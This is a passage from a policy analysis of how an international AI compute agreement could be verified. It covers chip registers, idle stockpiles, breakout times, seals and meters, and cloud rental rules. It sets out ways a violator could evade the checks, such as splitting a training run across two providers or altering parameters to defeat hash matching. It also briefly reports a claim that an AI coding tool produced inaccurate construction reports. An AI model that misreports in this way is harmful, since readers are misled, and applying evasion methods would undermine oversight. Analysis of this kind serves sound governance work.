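To remedy this, the revised rule adds a second limit, on memory. A cluster is now covered if it has more than 15,840 TFLOP/s *or* more than 1,280 GB of accelerator memory, the amount in sixteen H100s. The table applies both versions of the rule to chips, using NVIDIA's published speeds and memory sizes.

| Chip | 16-bit speed (TFLOP/s) | Memory (GB) | Most chips unregistered, 2025 rule | Most chips unregistered, amended rule |
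|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 80 | 50 | 16 |
| H20 | 148 | 96 | 107 | 13 |
| H100 | 990 | 80 | 16 | 16 |
| H200 | 990 | 141 | 16 | 9 |

A site can only train a model that fits in its memory. In a common setup, each parameter takes about 16 bytes, because the computer stores the parameter, its correction and some running averages. At that rate, 1,280 GB holds about 80 billion parameters, with no room left for intermediate results. An evader who wants a larger model must split it between sites, which then have to exchange intermediate results over the internet throughout the run.

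MIRI estimates that the amendment nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model on unregistered hardware and forces the evader to use five times as many sites. The amendment makes no difference to a site built from H100s, so the estimate presumably assumes the evader uses chips with a lot of memory for their speed. For those chips, the table shows reductions of about threefold (A100) and eightfold (H20), so a factor of five is plausible. However, the figures come from simulating networks larger than anyone had tried, and MIRI released them before the full research report.

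They also concern frontier-scale models, for which MIRI expects an evader to need tens of thousands of sites, with technicians visiting each one. It is hard to imagine keeping that secret. Breaking the draft's own ban at 10^24 FLOP would take far fewer sites. Ten sites with sixteen H100s each would reach that total in about a year, even with slow connections limiting the chips to 20% of their rated speed. The 160 chips would cost around $5 million, and the memory limit doesn't affect them. The obstacle to such a network is the difficulty of obtaining that many chips that nobody is tracking.

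### Following new chips out of the factory

Koopmanschap and Barten propose tracking every new AI chip from fabrication through testing and packaging to installation in a monitored facility, and refusing by default any transfer outside the system.

Only a few companies work at the start of the AI chip supply chain. Besides TSMC's factories, inspectors would have to monitor SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, the only three companies that make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. The processor and its memory are then joined in one package, a step that TSMC also dominates, with no competitor at a comparable scale. Inspectors could check the records from each stage against the others. Each model of chip takes a fixed number of memory stacks, so inspectors who know how many stacks a packaging plant received can calculate how many chips it should have produced. They would also have to account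 for defective chips and confirm that they were destroyed, because otherwise a plant could report working chips as defective and divert them.

After packaging, more companies handle the chips. Chip companies often deliver them to firms that assemble servers, and those firms deliver the servers to the company that will run them. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that theft or diversion along the way gets easier as the number of chips needed for a violation falls. They still consider tracking sufficient for now, mainly because the parties can, as a last resort, stop production at any factory that can't be tracked, and because nobody can currently build a factory for frontier AI chips in secret.

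That argument is strongest for chips made in Taiwan. Huawei's supply depends on factories in China, where foreign inspectors could count chips only with the Chinese government's consent. Koopmanschap and Barten do not settle how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement. It would be hard to ask China for this access without offering inspections of American chip designers and data centres in return.

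Listing the chips already sold is harder because nobody recorded them for a treaty as they passed these checkpoints. They may have been resold since, and their owners may have reasons not to declare them. But once every new chip is tracked, the number of unlisted chips can't grow, and it will fall over several years as old chips wear out.

The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has been doubling every nine months, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. If the total stock of AI chips kept growing 2.6-fold a year, the rate Li measured, it would go from about 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 to more than 50 million at the end of 2026. Delaying an agreement by that year would add some 30 million H100-equivalents to the stock that has to be found.

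### The chips already sold

The best-known public count is Koopmanschap and Barten's, which uses Epoch AI's data. They put the world stock at 20.2 million AI chips, of which Epoch traced 15.7 million to an owning company. Of the other 4.5 million, 1.12 million belong to Chinese owners as a group, and 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten write "chips", but the unit is almost certainly H100-equivalents, because Epoch's essay *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* puts total sales through the end of 2025 at about 20 million H100-equivalents. The number of physical chips would be different.

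Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* estimates total chip sales from company accounts, analysts' figures and press reports, then divides them among buyers. Nobody followed a chip to a building or matched a serial number to a buyer, so describing the chips as "traced to an owner" overstates what the method can do. The estimates give a reasonable picture of who bought how much, but an inspector can't use them to find a chip.

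Location is the most serious omission. Companies often build data centres outside their home country, so knowing who owns a chip does not establish which country it is in. Epoch could name the owners of 78% of the stock but had identified the facilities holding only 15%, about 3 million H100-equivalents. An earlier dataset of individual machines, in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), covered an estimated 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer performance. Both projects relied on public evidence, and governments with access to company records could do much better.

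The company that uses a chip may not own it. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives a median estimate of about 1.7 million H100-equivalents used by OpenAI at the end of 2025. OpenAI owned very few of these, and the chips it rents are counted under cloud companies such as Microsoft and Oracle.

A chip that has been counted may not be running yet. Epoch AI mostly counts chips when the seller records the revenue, which can be when they reach a server assembler, weeks or months before anyone switches them on. Assuming a three-month delay, about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were in operation. Epoch's ownership figures exclude sellers' unsold inventory. Its headline numbers also exclude smuggled chips, though it added a separate estimate of those in April 2026.

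These gaps matter most for the remainder, where a hidden cluster would be. Koopmanschap and Barten think that further work could trace much of the 4.5 million, leaving "on the order of a million" unaccounted for, and they treat this as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. But the remainder is a small difference between two large estimates, so errors in either affect it greatly. In March 2026 Epoch AI (2026) reduced its estimate for one Amazon chip, the Trainium2, from about 2.5 million units to 1.4 million after Amazon disclosed its volumes. In April Epoch AI (2026) found that it had counted some of Oracle's chips twice, which had added around a million H100-equivalents to the "Other" category and the world total. That error alone was about as large as the number of chips that Koopmanschap and Barten expect to remain unaccounted for. The bound also offers little reassurance,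 because a million H100-equivalents could perform 10^24 FLOP in under an hour at 40% of their rated speed.

Newer figures give a better idea of where chips have gone. Epoch's researchers used customs records and domestic production data to estimate how much computing power had arrived in each country since 2022. Bogaart and colleagues report that the United States received 72% and China about 10%, including the chips China makes itself. According to the ownership data, Chinese companies owned 5.5% of the stock at the end of 2025, but that figure is based on the buyer's nationality rather than where the chips went.

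Concentrated ownership would make a first inventory easier. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held about 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Their purchase records could fill most of a register within weeks, but China would then have to decide whether to trust those records.

### Registers and location checks

Seven of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include a register of chip locations. At a minimum, each entry would need the chip's serial number, type, owner and location, with a record of every transfer until the chip is destroyed. A register can't reveal a chip that nobody entered, but it makes cheating riskier because finding an unregistered chip is enough to establish a violation, whatever the chip was used for.

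In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) favour tracking chips over looking for data centres, because secret data centres may be hard to detect and distributed training lets many small data centres act as one large one. Chips come from a supply chain narrow enough to monitor. The paper describes two ways to confirm that a listed chip is where its owner claims.

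A remote check of a chip's location measures how long the chip takes to reply to a query. A server at a known place sends the query, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key stored inside it. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the signed reply arrives 4 milliseconds after the query was sent, the chip is at most 400 kilometres away. The owner can make the chip seem more distant by delaying the reply, but can't make the reply arrive sooner. Queries from several servers narrow the area.

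The check fails if someone extracts the key, because they can put it in an ordinary computer near the server and move the chip elsewhere. The method also locates a chip only to within a region. Scher and Thiergart count this as an advantage, because a state may not want to reveal exactly where its data centres are, and it would be enough to detect most smuggling between distant countries. It wouldn't show whether a chip had been moved from a monitored facility to a warehouse across town, which is necessary for the MIRI draft.

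In 2026, remote checks were not yet ready for a treaty to rely on. In late 2025, Scher and colleagues described them as at an early stage and warned that owners could get around them by not updating their chips' firmware, the built-in software that controls the hardware. Koopmanschap and Barten's system relies on inspectors with continuing physical access, and they describe the technical methods that might replace some of this access as proposed but not finished. Older chips would also need an added processor for remote checks to work on them.

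Physical inspection could start immediately. Inspectors would visit each declared data centre, count the chips, and install cameras to check that none are removed. They wouldn't have to check every serial number to catch a large diversion. If 1,000 chips are missing from a facility that declares 100,000, an inspector who checks 300 at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. If only 16 are missing, the inspector would have to check about 17,000 to have the same chance.

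## Idle and stockpiled chips

An inspector can count every chip in a building without knowing how many are in use. Owners keep spares, machines break down, and in 2026 some buyers received chips before they had anywhere to plug them in. Idle chips perform no operations, so they add nothing to any training run's total FLOP. But their owners can use them later, so a treaty that ignored idle chips would let a state stockpile chips it could use to break the treaty.

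### Kinds of idle chip

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that AI companies regularly publish how they divide their compute. They define idle compute as compute "that is not turned on or is not in use", and list hot spares, downtime and new racks not yet in use as examples. A hot spare is a chip kept on and connected so that it can replace one that fails. Large training runs need hot spares because a chip can fail every few hours, as happened during the training of Llama 3.

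A treaty would also have to cover chips that haven't reached a working data centre, and chips that the treaty itself has switched off.

| Kind | Why it is idle | What it needs before it can train a model |
|---|---|---|
| Hot spare | Waiting for another chip to fail | Nothing |
| Downtime | Fault, maintenance or a gap between jobs | A repair or a new job |
| New rack | Installed but not yet in service | Final testing |
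| Chip awaiting power | The site has too little electricity | A grid connection or generators |
| Warehouse stock | The site isn't ready, or the maker has no buyer | A building, power and installation |
| Agreed shutdown | Inspectors can't confirm that its use is permitted | Permission, or an owner willing to break the seals |

Shutdowns required by the agreement could become the largest source of idle chips. The MIRI draft requires owners to power off any chips whose use inspectors can't verify. Scher and colleagues expect that, until monitoring technology matures, chips would have to be either monitored continuously on site or shut down. If too few inspectors were ready when the agreement took effect, many data centres would have to stop operating.

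A single figure for idle compute can hide whether some chips went unused or all of them stopped for part of the time. In their November 2026 proposal, Dean and Larsen suggest a disclosure every two weeks and give an example for an imaginary company with 7% of its compute idle. Over two weeks, 7% could mean that 7% of the chips never ran, or that every chip stopped for about a day. The company has a group of chips it could use for something else only in the first case.

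### How many chips are waiting

Outsiders mostly have to infer the number of idle chips from sales. If chips take three months to go from sale to use, about 4 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were not yet in use. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* also considers a six-month delay, which would raise the number to 8 million.

The evidence is mixed on how long chips take to become available for use after NVIDIA records their sale. The cloud company CoreWeave said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and by late 2025 it had cut this to weeks. But installation may be only part of the delay, because NVIDIA can record a sale before the cloud company receives the chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* allows several months between NVIDIA's sales and the chips becoming available to OpenAI.

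Most of these chips are probably in transit rather than stuck, but their number rises with sales, which double about every nine months. If the world's stock passes 50 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026 and a fifth of it is still waiting, as in the three-month case for 2025, about 10 million will be idle for this reason alone. Sales figures also leave out chips that manufacturers still hold. Epoch AI has to adjust its production estimates for growing inventories and for chips that export controls have left without a buyer.

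Power also appears to have become a bottleneck. A Morgan Stanley report warned of "more semiconductors being built than there are places to put them" (quoted in Bryant, 2026, *The AI giants are facing a severe case of financial indigestion*). The bank's analysts expect US data-centre developers to be short of about a third of the electricity needed for the chips sold through 2028.

That is a forecast, and Bryant thought the big cloud companies would probably avoid storing chips that might go out of date. Amazon, for example, had usually bought servers only a few months before a data centre opened. Later that month, *"Dark GPUs" at Amazon show the limits of the AI buildout* (TechSpot, 2026) summarised internal Amazon emails obtained by Business Insider. Amazon expected to receive about $5 billion of NVIDIA racks in August and roughly $3 billion more each month after that. Some of its US sites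 lacked the power to install them, so Amazon was putting racks in warehouses. One team complained that it had no clear forecast of when all the chips would be installed. Amazon defended storing finished racks as "best business practice".

At the 2025 price of about $31,000 per H100, $5 billion would buy about 160,000 of them. This is a rough estimate because a rack's price covers more than its chips and newer chips offer more performance per dollar. Amazon hasn't said what share of the racks went into storage. It isn't the only company with this problem. In an October 2025 remark collected by the investor Tunguz, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said he might have "a bunch of chips sitting in inventory that I can't plug in" for lack of finished buildings.

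Figures on construction are weaker evidence. Bryant cites the market intelligence firm Currence, which found that half of the large data-centre projects announced for 2026 hadn't broken ground. *AI芯片越造越多，数据中心电却不够用*, 卜's Chinese summary of Bryant's column, adds that AI companies hold nearly $350 billion of assets not yet in service. Those assets presumably include a lot of half-finished buildings, and a project that hasn't broken ground may not have any chips waiting for it. The research firm SemiAnalysis accepts that delays and cancellations are happening but rejects the popular claim that half of 2026's US data centres are delayed. It says that people are publishing inaccurate reports compiled by Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding tool, and that the tool takes unfounded announcements at face value and gets construction timelines wrong.

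Millions of H100-equivalents are idle at any given time for ordinary commercial reasons, so an inspector who found a warehouse full of them in 2026 would have no particular reason to suspect a secret project.

### Counting idle chips as zero or in full

An idle chip counts fully toward a limit on capacity but not toward a limit on use, because it adds no FLOP to the total. The MIRI draft's hardware rule is a limit on capacity. It covers any cluster of more than sixteen H100-equivalents in one place, even if they aren't plugged in, so Amazon would have to declare the warehouses where it stores that many chips.

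If the agreement counts only the compute that states use, a state can comply fully while stockpiling chips to use after it leaves. Rivals that notice the purchases may want reserves of their own, and every party could end up with a stockpile of unused chips without violating the agreement.

A ceiling on capacity discourages stockpiling, since each idle chip takes up part of the owner's allowance without being used. Owners would keep fewer spares and run their remaining chips harder. They would also have a reason to report working chips as broken, or to sell old ones to small buyers whom inspectors don't monitor.

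Power shortages could lead companies to remove old chips from data centres even without a treaty. Bryant reports the research group BloombergNEF's suggestion that companies could make room for NVIDIA's newest chips by removing older, less efficient ones. The removed chips would still work. The MIRI draft treats broken, surplus and decommissioned chips as functional until the technical body has a certificate of their destruction, and it bars anyone from salvaging or reselling the parts without permission. Scher and colleagues also suggest that governments buy broken chips cheaply, so that nobody repairs them for use at an unmonitored site.

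Drafters of a rule based on shares of compute have to decide whether idle chips count toward the total. In Dean and Larsen's example, research that makes AI more capable takes 64% of the company's total compute, or 69% of the compute in use. If a government capped such research at 60% of the total, the company could comply without cutting any research by buying about 7% more chips and storing them unused. Excluding idle chips from the total would close this loophole. If the rule instead sets a minimum share, such as the 70% of compute for outside customers that Lifland and colleagues suggest, including idle chips in the total makes the target harder to meet.

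The MIRI draft limits use and registers capacity. It also lets its Executive Council, initially the United States and China, cap annual chip production at a level that replaces ageing chips and allows modest growth. Scher and colleagues include this power specifically to prevent stockpiling.

### Breakout time

Breakout time is how long a party that abandons an agreement would need to train a forbidden model. The computing alone takes:

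Time = FLOP needed ÷ (number of chips × speed × utilisation)

At 10^15 FLOP/s and 40% utilisation, each H100-equivalent performs 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second. A million of them perform 4 × 10^20 FLOP per second, so they reach 10^24 FLOP in 2,500 seconds, about 42 minutes. The table gives times for other stocks and larger runs at the same utilisation. For comparison, training Llama 3.1 405B took about 4 × 10^25 FLOP.

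| H100-equivalents | 10^24 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 years | 495 years | 4,950 years |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 8 years | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 9.5 months | 8 years |
| 70,000 | 10 hours | 41 days | 14 months |
| 1 million | 42 minutes | 3 days | 29 days |

Scher and colleagues at MIRI estimate that sixteen H100s would take 730 days to reach 10^24 FLOP, instead of five years, because they assume 8-bit arithmetic at 50% utilisation, which gives the same number of operations per second as 16-bit arithmetic at full speed. At 40% utilisation in 8-bit, the run would take about two and a half years. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* repeats the 730-day figure, calls a run of that length "unprecedentedly long", and says inspectors might detect it.

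The row for 70,000 chips matches the idle share in Dean and Larsen's example if the company owned a million H100-equivalents. That size is realistic, since OpenAI used about 1.7 million at the end of 2025 and Anthropic probably used at least a million. The company could report that 7% of its chips were idle without raising suspicion, and those chips could perform 10^26 FLOP, a hundred times MIRI's limit, in 41 days. It would take longer in practice, because some of the idle chips would be broken and the spares would be scattered across many buildings. New racks installed together in one hall would be much more useful to a violator.

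The minimum training time given by the formula is least realistic for short runs on many chips. Training proceeds in steps, and each step starts from the parameters the previous one produced. To finish in 42 minutes, a run with 100,000 steps would have to complete one every 25 milliseconds, and exchanging corrections among a million chips that fast would be difficult. Someone with a million chips would more likely train a much larger model, or many models at once.

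Installing chips from a warehouse can take longer than the training run itself. If installation takes three months, a million stored H100s would reach 10^27 FLOP in about four months, compared with one month if they were already installed. At 700 watts each, they would also need 700 megawatts before cooling. A state already short of electricity would have to switch something else off to run them. Warehouse stock is therefore a slower threat than idle racks in a powered hall, though the two would look the same in a register that lists only H100-equivalents.

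### Checking that chips are off

Inspectors can confirm that a data centre is off more easily than they can work out what a running one is doing. Training and permitted inference both draw power, while a building full of switched-off chips should draw very little. Ten thousand H100s at full load would use 7 megawatts, which a meter on the building's supply would show immediately. Sixteen would use about 11 kilowatts, which in a large building could be mistaken for lighting and air conditioning. An owner could bypass the meter with a generator or a second cable, so inspectors would also want to measure heat.

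Seals and cameras can detect what a meter misses. A seal is a tag or wire that nobody can remove without leaving a trace, and inspectors could put seals on each rack's door and power connection. Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states don't divert nuclear material to weapons. The IAEA has more than 23,000 seals, over 1,400 cameras, and 400 radiation and other sensors in place.

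An ordinary seal reveals a break-in only when somebody looks at it. If inspectors visited once a month, the owner of 10,000 H100-equivalents could open the racks after a visit and reach 10^24 FLOP in three days, weeks before the next visit. The interval between checks has to be shorter than the breakout time, which is seven hours for 100,000 H100-equivalents. This is a good reason for the draft to require continual verification, by inspectors on site or by approved devices. The US nuclear regulator already keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial power plant.

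None of these measures suits hot spares, which sit among working machines and have to start without warning, so nobody can seal them. Counting them as working chips would be simpler.

Inspectors could slow a restart by removing parts, such as power supplies or the fast cables between machines, and storing them under foreign guard. If they removed only the fast cables, the chips could still serve customers over slower ones because, according to Scher and colleagues, training with 2025 methods needs much more bandwidth than inference does. But cables are easy to replace, and an owner who planned to cheat could keep a second set.

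Moving chips to fewer, monitored sites makes every other check easier. Under the MIRI draft, large data centres can keep their chips, but the owners of small clusters must move theirs. States must give the technical body 14 days' notice of any planned chip transfer, and the body must approve it. Scher and colleagues also give a military argument for consolidation, since other states can more easily watch and disable chips that are in a few known places. The host government may refuse consolidation for that reason.

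Destroying the chips is the most certain method. Inspectors would still have to test them and match their serial numbers first, because otherwise an owner could hand over dummies. The draft requires supervision of the destruction, a technique approved by the technical body, and a certificate of destruction submitted to that body.

| Method | Cost | Reversibility | Confidence that the chips stay off |
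|---|---|---|---|
| Power metering | Low | Immediate | Good for large clusters, poor for small ones |
| Seals and cameras | Low | Hours | Good if someone checks them continuously |
| Resident inspectors | Wages, and foreigners on sensitive sites | Hours | Good until the host expels them |
| Removing parts | Moderate | Days to months, depending on the part | Depends on whether the owner has replacements |
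| Moving chips to monitored sites | Transport and new buildings | Weeks | Good, but the host state can seize the site |
| Destruction | The full value of the chips | None without new chips | Near certain for the chips destroyed |

Replacing a million H100s at 2025 prices would cost about $31 billion, so states would want to be sure before destroying any. Using meters, seals and cameras together is cheap and easy to reverse, and would give other governments a prompt warning of a restart, though it can't physically stop one.

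### Destroying chips or letting them exist

The main argument for decommissioning chips is that leaving them in place might make breakout too quick for other states to respond, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge. They write that if governments scrapped the existing chips and the factories that make them, a country might need a decade or more to build the infrastructure for superintelligence. Building chip factories is also hard to hide. Inspectors would have far fewer sites to watch and would not have to distinguish permitted inference from forbidden training.

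Scrapping only part of the stock would achieve much less. Destroying nine-tenths of a million H100-equivalents would lengthen the time needed to reach 10^24 FLOP from 42 minutes to seven hours, which still leaves little time to intervene. For a run of that size to take a year at 40% utilisation, a state could keep only about 80 H100-equivalents. If the dangerous run were 10^27 FLOP, the state could keep about 80,000, which is still less than half a percent of the chips sold worldwide by the end of 2025.

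Scher and colleagues would nevertheless allow the chips to exist. They want people to keep the benefits of existing AI services, and they think an agreement that requires fewer sacrifices has a better chance politically. Letting states own chips under supervision also gives them a reason to join, since the draft denies chips to states that don't. They consider it feasible to track chips and verify their use, so they don't think a longer breakout time is clearly worth shutting everything down. They are optimistic that good verification and the political will to enforce the agreement would be enough.

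Whether that bet is a good one depends on how much compute a dangerous model needs, which MIRI says nobody knows. It set the ban at 10^24 FLOP as a precaution, well below the frontier models of the time, which it didn't consider dangerous in the relevant sense. A state that seized a million of its own monitored chips could break the ban within hours and still be far from superintelligence. Other governments would have about a month to stop a dangerous run that takes 10^27 FLOP, and almost ten months if it takes 10^28. But if 10^25 is enough, they would have seven hours, and only decommissioning the chips would give them time to act.

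Destruction also has a strategic drawback that the breakout formula leaves out, which is that it removes only declared chips. If everyone else scrapped theirs, a state that had hidden 10,000 would have an advantage that no one could match for years. If the declared chips were sealed instead, other states could restart theirs, though that would bring back the race the agreement was meant to prevent. Sealed chips could also be back in use within days if researchers found a way to build advanced AI safely, or if the danger turned out to be smaller than feared.

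Scher and colleagues estimate that AI chips last only a few years, so a low cap on production would gradually shrink the stock without anyone destroying working hardware. Chips in sealed storage might last longer than chips in use, so a treaty could set a date for scrapping them.

The draft does require a withdrawing state, during its 12-month notice period, to place its covered clusters and chip-making equipment under the Executive Council's control or make them permanently inoperable. A state leaving in order to use its chips would have little reason to comply. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this problem and cite North Korea, which left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its weapons programme despite sanctions.

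The paper describes stronger options but leaves them out of its draft agreement. New chips could carry locks that stop them working unless several governments keep renewing a licence, or states could place important data centres in third countries that would confiscate them if a state withdrew from the agreement. The United States and China could also install kill switches in each other's clusters, which would let either permanently disable the other's chips. Each government would have to trust the other not to use the switch in a crisis unrelated to AI.

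## Rented chips and cloud access

An agreement that counts chips must also specify which country each chip counts toward. Suppose an American company owns 5,000 H100s in a Malaysian data centre, and a Singaporean firm rents them to train a model for a developer in China. A treaty could reasonably count the chips toward any of the four countries.

Arrangements like this are plausible. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) describes Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company suspected of selling Chinese companies remote access to American AI chips. The largest developers, including OpenAI, also routinely rent chips.

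### Owner, location, customer or model

| Counting by | Where the 5,000 chips count | Main error |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | United States | A developer that rents all its chips appears to have none |
| Location | Malaysia | A country that hosts foreign data centres looks like a major AI developer |
| Customer | Singapore | Resellers and shell companies hide the real user |
| Model | The Chinese developer's model | Nobody can count a run they don't know about |

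Chips are easiest to count by owner, because sellers keep purchase records. But a state could then lower its total under a national ceiling by selling its data centres to a foreign company and renting them back.

The location of chips matters most for enforcement, because whoever controls the building can admit inspectors, cut the power or seize the chips. Location is also the best basis for estimating breakout time, since a state that breaks an agreement can make little use of chips it rents abroad if the host can switch them off. The MIRI draft relies mainly on location, because it requires each state to gather its chips into monitored facilities at home.

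Counting rented chips by customer comes closer to identifying the developer, but the customer on the contract may be renting on someone else's behalf. If a Singaporean firm rents chips for a Chinese developer and both report the rental, the same chips count twice.

A limit on the size of a training run has to count compute by model, because only that count includes all the work, wherever it took place. Counting by model doesn't work for limiting a stock of chips, because it leaves out idle chips.

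A treaty could therefore register chips by location and apply its training limits by model, using customer records to connect the two. But it can't let each state choose its own counting method. If the United States counted by owner and Malaysia by location, the 5,000 chips would be counted twice, and if they swapped methods, the chips wouldn't be counted at all.

### What a provider already knows

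A cloud company knows how many chips each customer rents, of what type and for how long, because it charges for them. It also knows which chips it has joined with fast connections, how much network traffic enters and leaves, and how much power the machines draw. It can learn all this without reading the customer's code or data.

These records support a rough guess about the type of work. A customer who rents a thousand tightly connected chips for a month and keeps them under steady load is probably training a model. If traffic comes from thousands of outside users and drops at night, the customer is probably running a chatbot. Reinforcement learning is harder to recognise because so much of it is inference. A customer who wants to hide the type of work could also imitate either pattern.

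The provider can calculate the maximum computation a customer could have done by multiplying chip-hours by the chips' peak speed. A thousand H100s rented for 25 days provide 600,000 chip-hours, or at most 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP at 16-bit precision. With utilisation between 20% and 60%, the actual total would be between 4.3 × 10^23 and 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP, so the provider can't tell from the bill whether the customer broke MIRI's ban at 10^24. Training in 8-bit precision could double all these figures, while time spent on other jobs would reduce the amount used for the training run.

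The upper bound is more useful for ruling customers out. Someone who rented 100,000 H100-hours could not have performed 10^24 FLOP on those chips, even in 8-bit precision at full speed. But the bound covers only one provider's chips, and the customer may have rented more elsewhere.

Some developers have no outside provider. Google trains models on its own TPUs, so the company that keeps the machine records also has a reason to alter them. A separate cloud company is a more reliable source, but it still has a reason to protect the customer if that customer brings in much of its revenue.

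### One run on two clouds

Suppose a developer trains a model for 25 days on 1,000 H100s from provider A. The developer then copies the parameters to provider B and continues training for 30 days on 800 H100s.

| | Provider A | Provider B | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip-hours | 600,000 | 576,000 | 1,176,000 |
| FLOP at 40% utilisation | 8.6 × 10^23 | 8.3 × 10^23 | 1.7 × 10^24 |
| Upper bound at 16 bits | 2.2 × 10^24 | 2.1 × 10^24 | 4.2 × 10^24 |

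If compute is estimated at 40% utilisation, each provider would see a legal run, although the whole run exceeds the ban's threshold by about 70%. The two sites don't need a fast connection because they never work at the same time. For a model with 40 billion parameters, the saved file might be 640 GB, which takes about an hour and a half to send at one gigabit per second. Under the MIRI draft, both sites would be large enough to require monitoring, but inspectors would still have to realise that the two jobs were one run.

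Providers could make splitting harder by reporting any customer whose upper bound exceeds the limit. Both providers in the example would then file a report. At 40% utilisation, a developer would need at least three providers to exceed 10^24 FLOP while keeping every provider's upper bound below it. At 20%, it would need at least six. This rule would also cause many false alarms, since anyone who rented a thousand H100s for twelve days would trigger a report.

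Somebody would then have to combine the reports, which would need to include the customer's verified identity and ultimate owner, the type and number of chips, the start and end times, and which model each job started from and which it produced. Each provider could calculate a hash, a short code derived from a file, for the model's parameters at the start and end of a job. If the last hash from one provider matched the first hash from another, the two jobs would belong to the same run, and neither provider would have to reveal the model. This works for honest developers, but a dishonest one could change one parameter before the transfer so that the hashes no longer matched.

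An auditor would therefore also need the developer's account of the run. Dean and Larsen propose that AI companies log every research workload with its owner, chip type, chip-hours, time window, code and datasets. An auditor who knew which providers to ask could compare this log with their bills and find any rental the developer had left out. Dean and Larsen count computing done outside the company among the loopholes that worry them most, and warn that companies could drift into it without deliberate deception. They want each company to state explicitly that it does no such computing. An international agreement could go further and require every provider in its member states to report large rentals to one body.

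### Identity checks and US law

Adding up rentals only works if the body can tell that two accounts belong to the same customer. Banks face a similar problem with money laundering, and cloud companies can adopt their "know your customer" checks. The checks have to identify the parent company, because a developer can easily rent through a subsidiary.

American law has moved in this direction, although its purpose is to keep computing power from China rather than to enforce an agreement with it. For years the United States restricted the sale of advanced chips but not their rental. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) concluded in 2009 that export rules did not cover providing computing capacity through the cloud, and reaffirmed this in 2014. The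 Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have introduced worldwide licensing for advanced chips, but the government never enforced it.

In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* introduced case-by-case review for exports of certain chips to China and Macau. One condition is that the recipient must screen its own customers to prevent unauthorised remote access.

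The larger change came on 19 November, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect. It requires a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if the sender knows that the data centre will provide "significant" computing power to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. Data centres and chip exporters must investigate who owns and controls their customers. An exemption covers commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose posts on social media.

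Under the rule, a foreign data centre also needs a licence if it starts renting its chips to a Chinese company years after buying them. Data centres already providing this much computing power have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain one. BIS also now requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a high risk of diversion. American-owned companies there are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments.

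Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that "significant" begins at 12 million units of total processing performance, the same speed-times-bits measure that MIRI uses. That equals about 760 H100s, nearly fifty times MIRI's hardware threshold. A customer just below the 12-million-unit threshold could reach 10^24 FLOP in about 38 days at 40% utilisation.

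BIS applies the threshold to a single data centre or to "linked" data centres, which share resources and balance work as one system. Two unconnected providers would presumably count separately, so a Chinese developer could rent 700 H100s from each without either provider needing a licence. As in the example of the split run, the weakness is that BIS limits capacity at a site and nobody has to add up one customer's use across several sites.

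The rule is also aimed abroad. Its purpose, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), is to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions by using data centres in third countries. Chips that an American company installs in the United States don't need an export licence because they never leave the country. Rogelberg (2026) reports in *U.S. lawmakers crack down on smuggled chips* that the Commerce Department has been letting Chinese companies use NVIDIA hardware in the United States, as it did under President Biden.

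In June 2026, US Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced a bill that would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries to the Commerce Department, according to *US Lawmakers Target China AI Loophole with Cloud Security Act* (2026). Voluntary reports might provide useful tips, but they couldn't support a count, because a missing report could mean either that nothing happened or that the provider chose not to report it.

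The European Union's AI Act places its duties on the company that provides the model, whether or not that company rented the chips.

### States outside an agreement

Countries that refuse to join an agreement could still rent chips from countries that have joined. In a post, the MIRI Technical Governance Team proposes denying non-members both the coalition's chips and the means to make their own. Members could use the coalition's clusters for socially beneficial purposes. Under the draft's research rules, people and companies from member states also couldn't fund, host or equip banned research anywhere, so an American cloud company couldn't avoid the rules by opening a data centre in a non-member state.

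The value of denying non-members cloud access depends on how well inspectors can check what chips are doing. If they can reliably detect any prohibited training in the coalition's data centres, they don't need to know a customer's nationality to stop it, and denial is mostly an economic penalty. If they can't, identity checks become the main safeguard, and a non-member can try to evade them by renting through a reseller in a member state.

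The penalty would also affect customers who have nothing to do with frontier AI, such as a hospital in a non-member state that rents chips to analyse scans. An agreement could bar cloud providers from renting large clusters to such customers but let them sell access to finished models, though that would leave developers another way around the restriction.

### Buying another model's outputs

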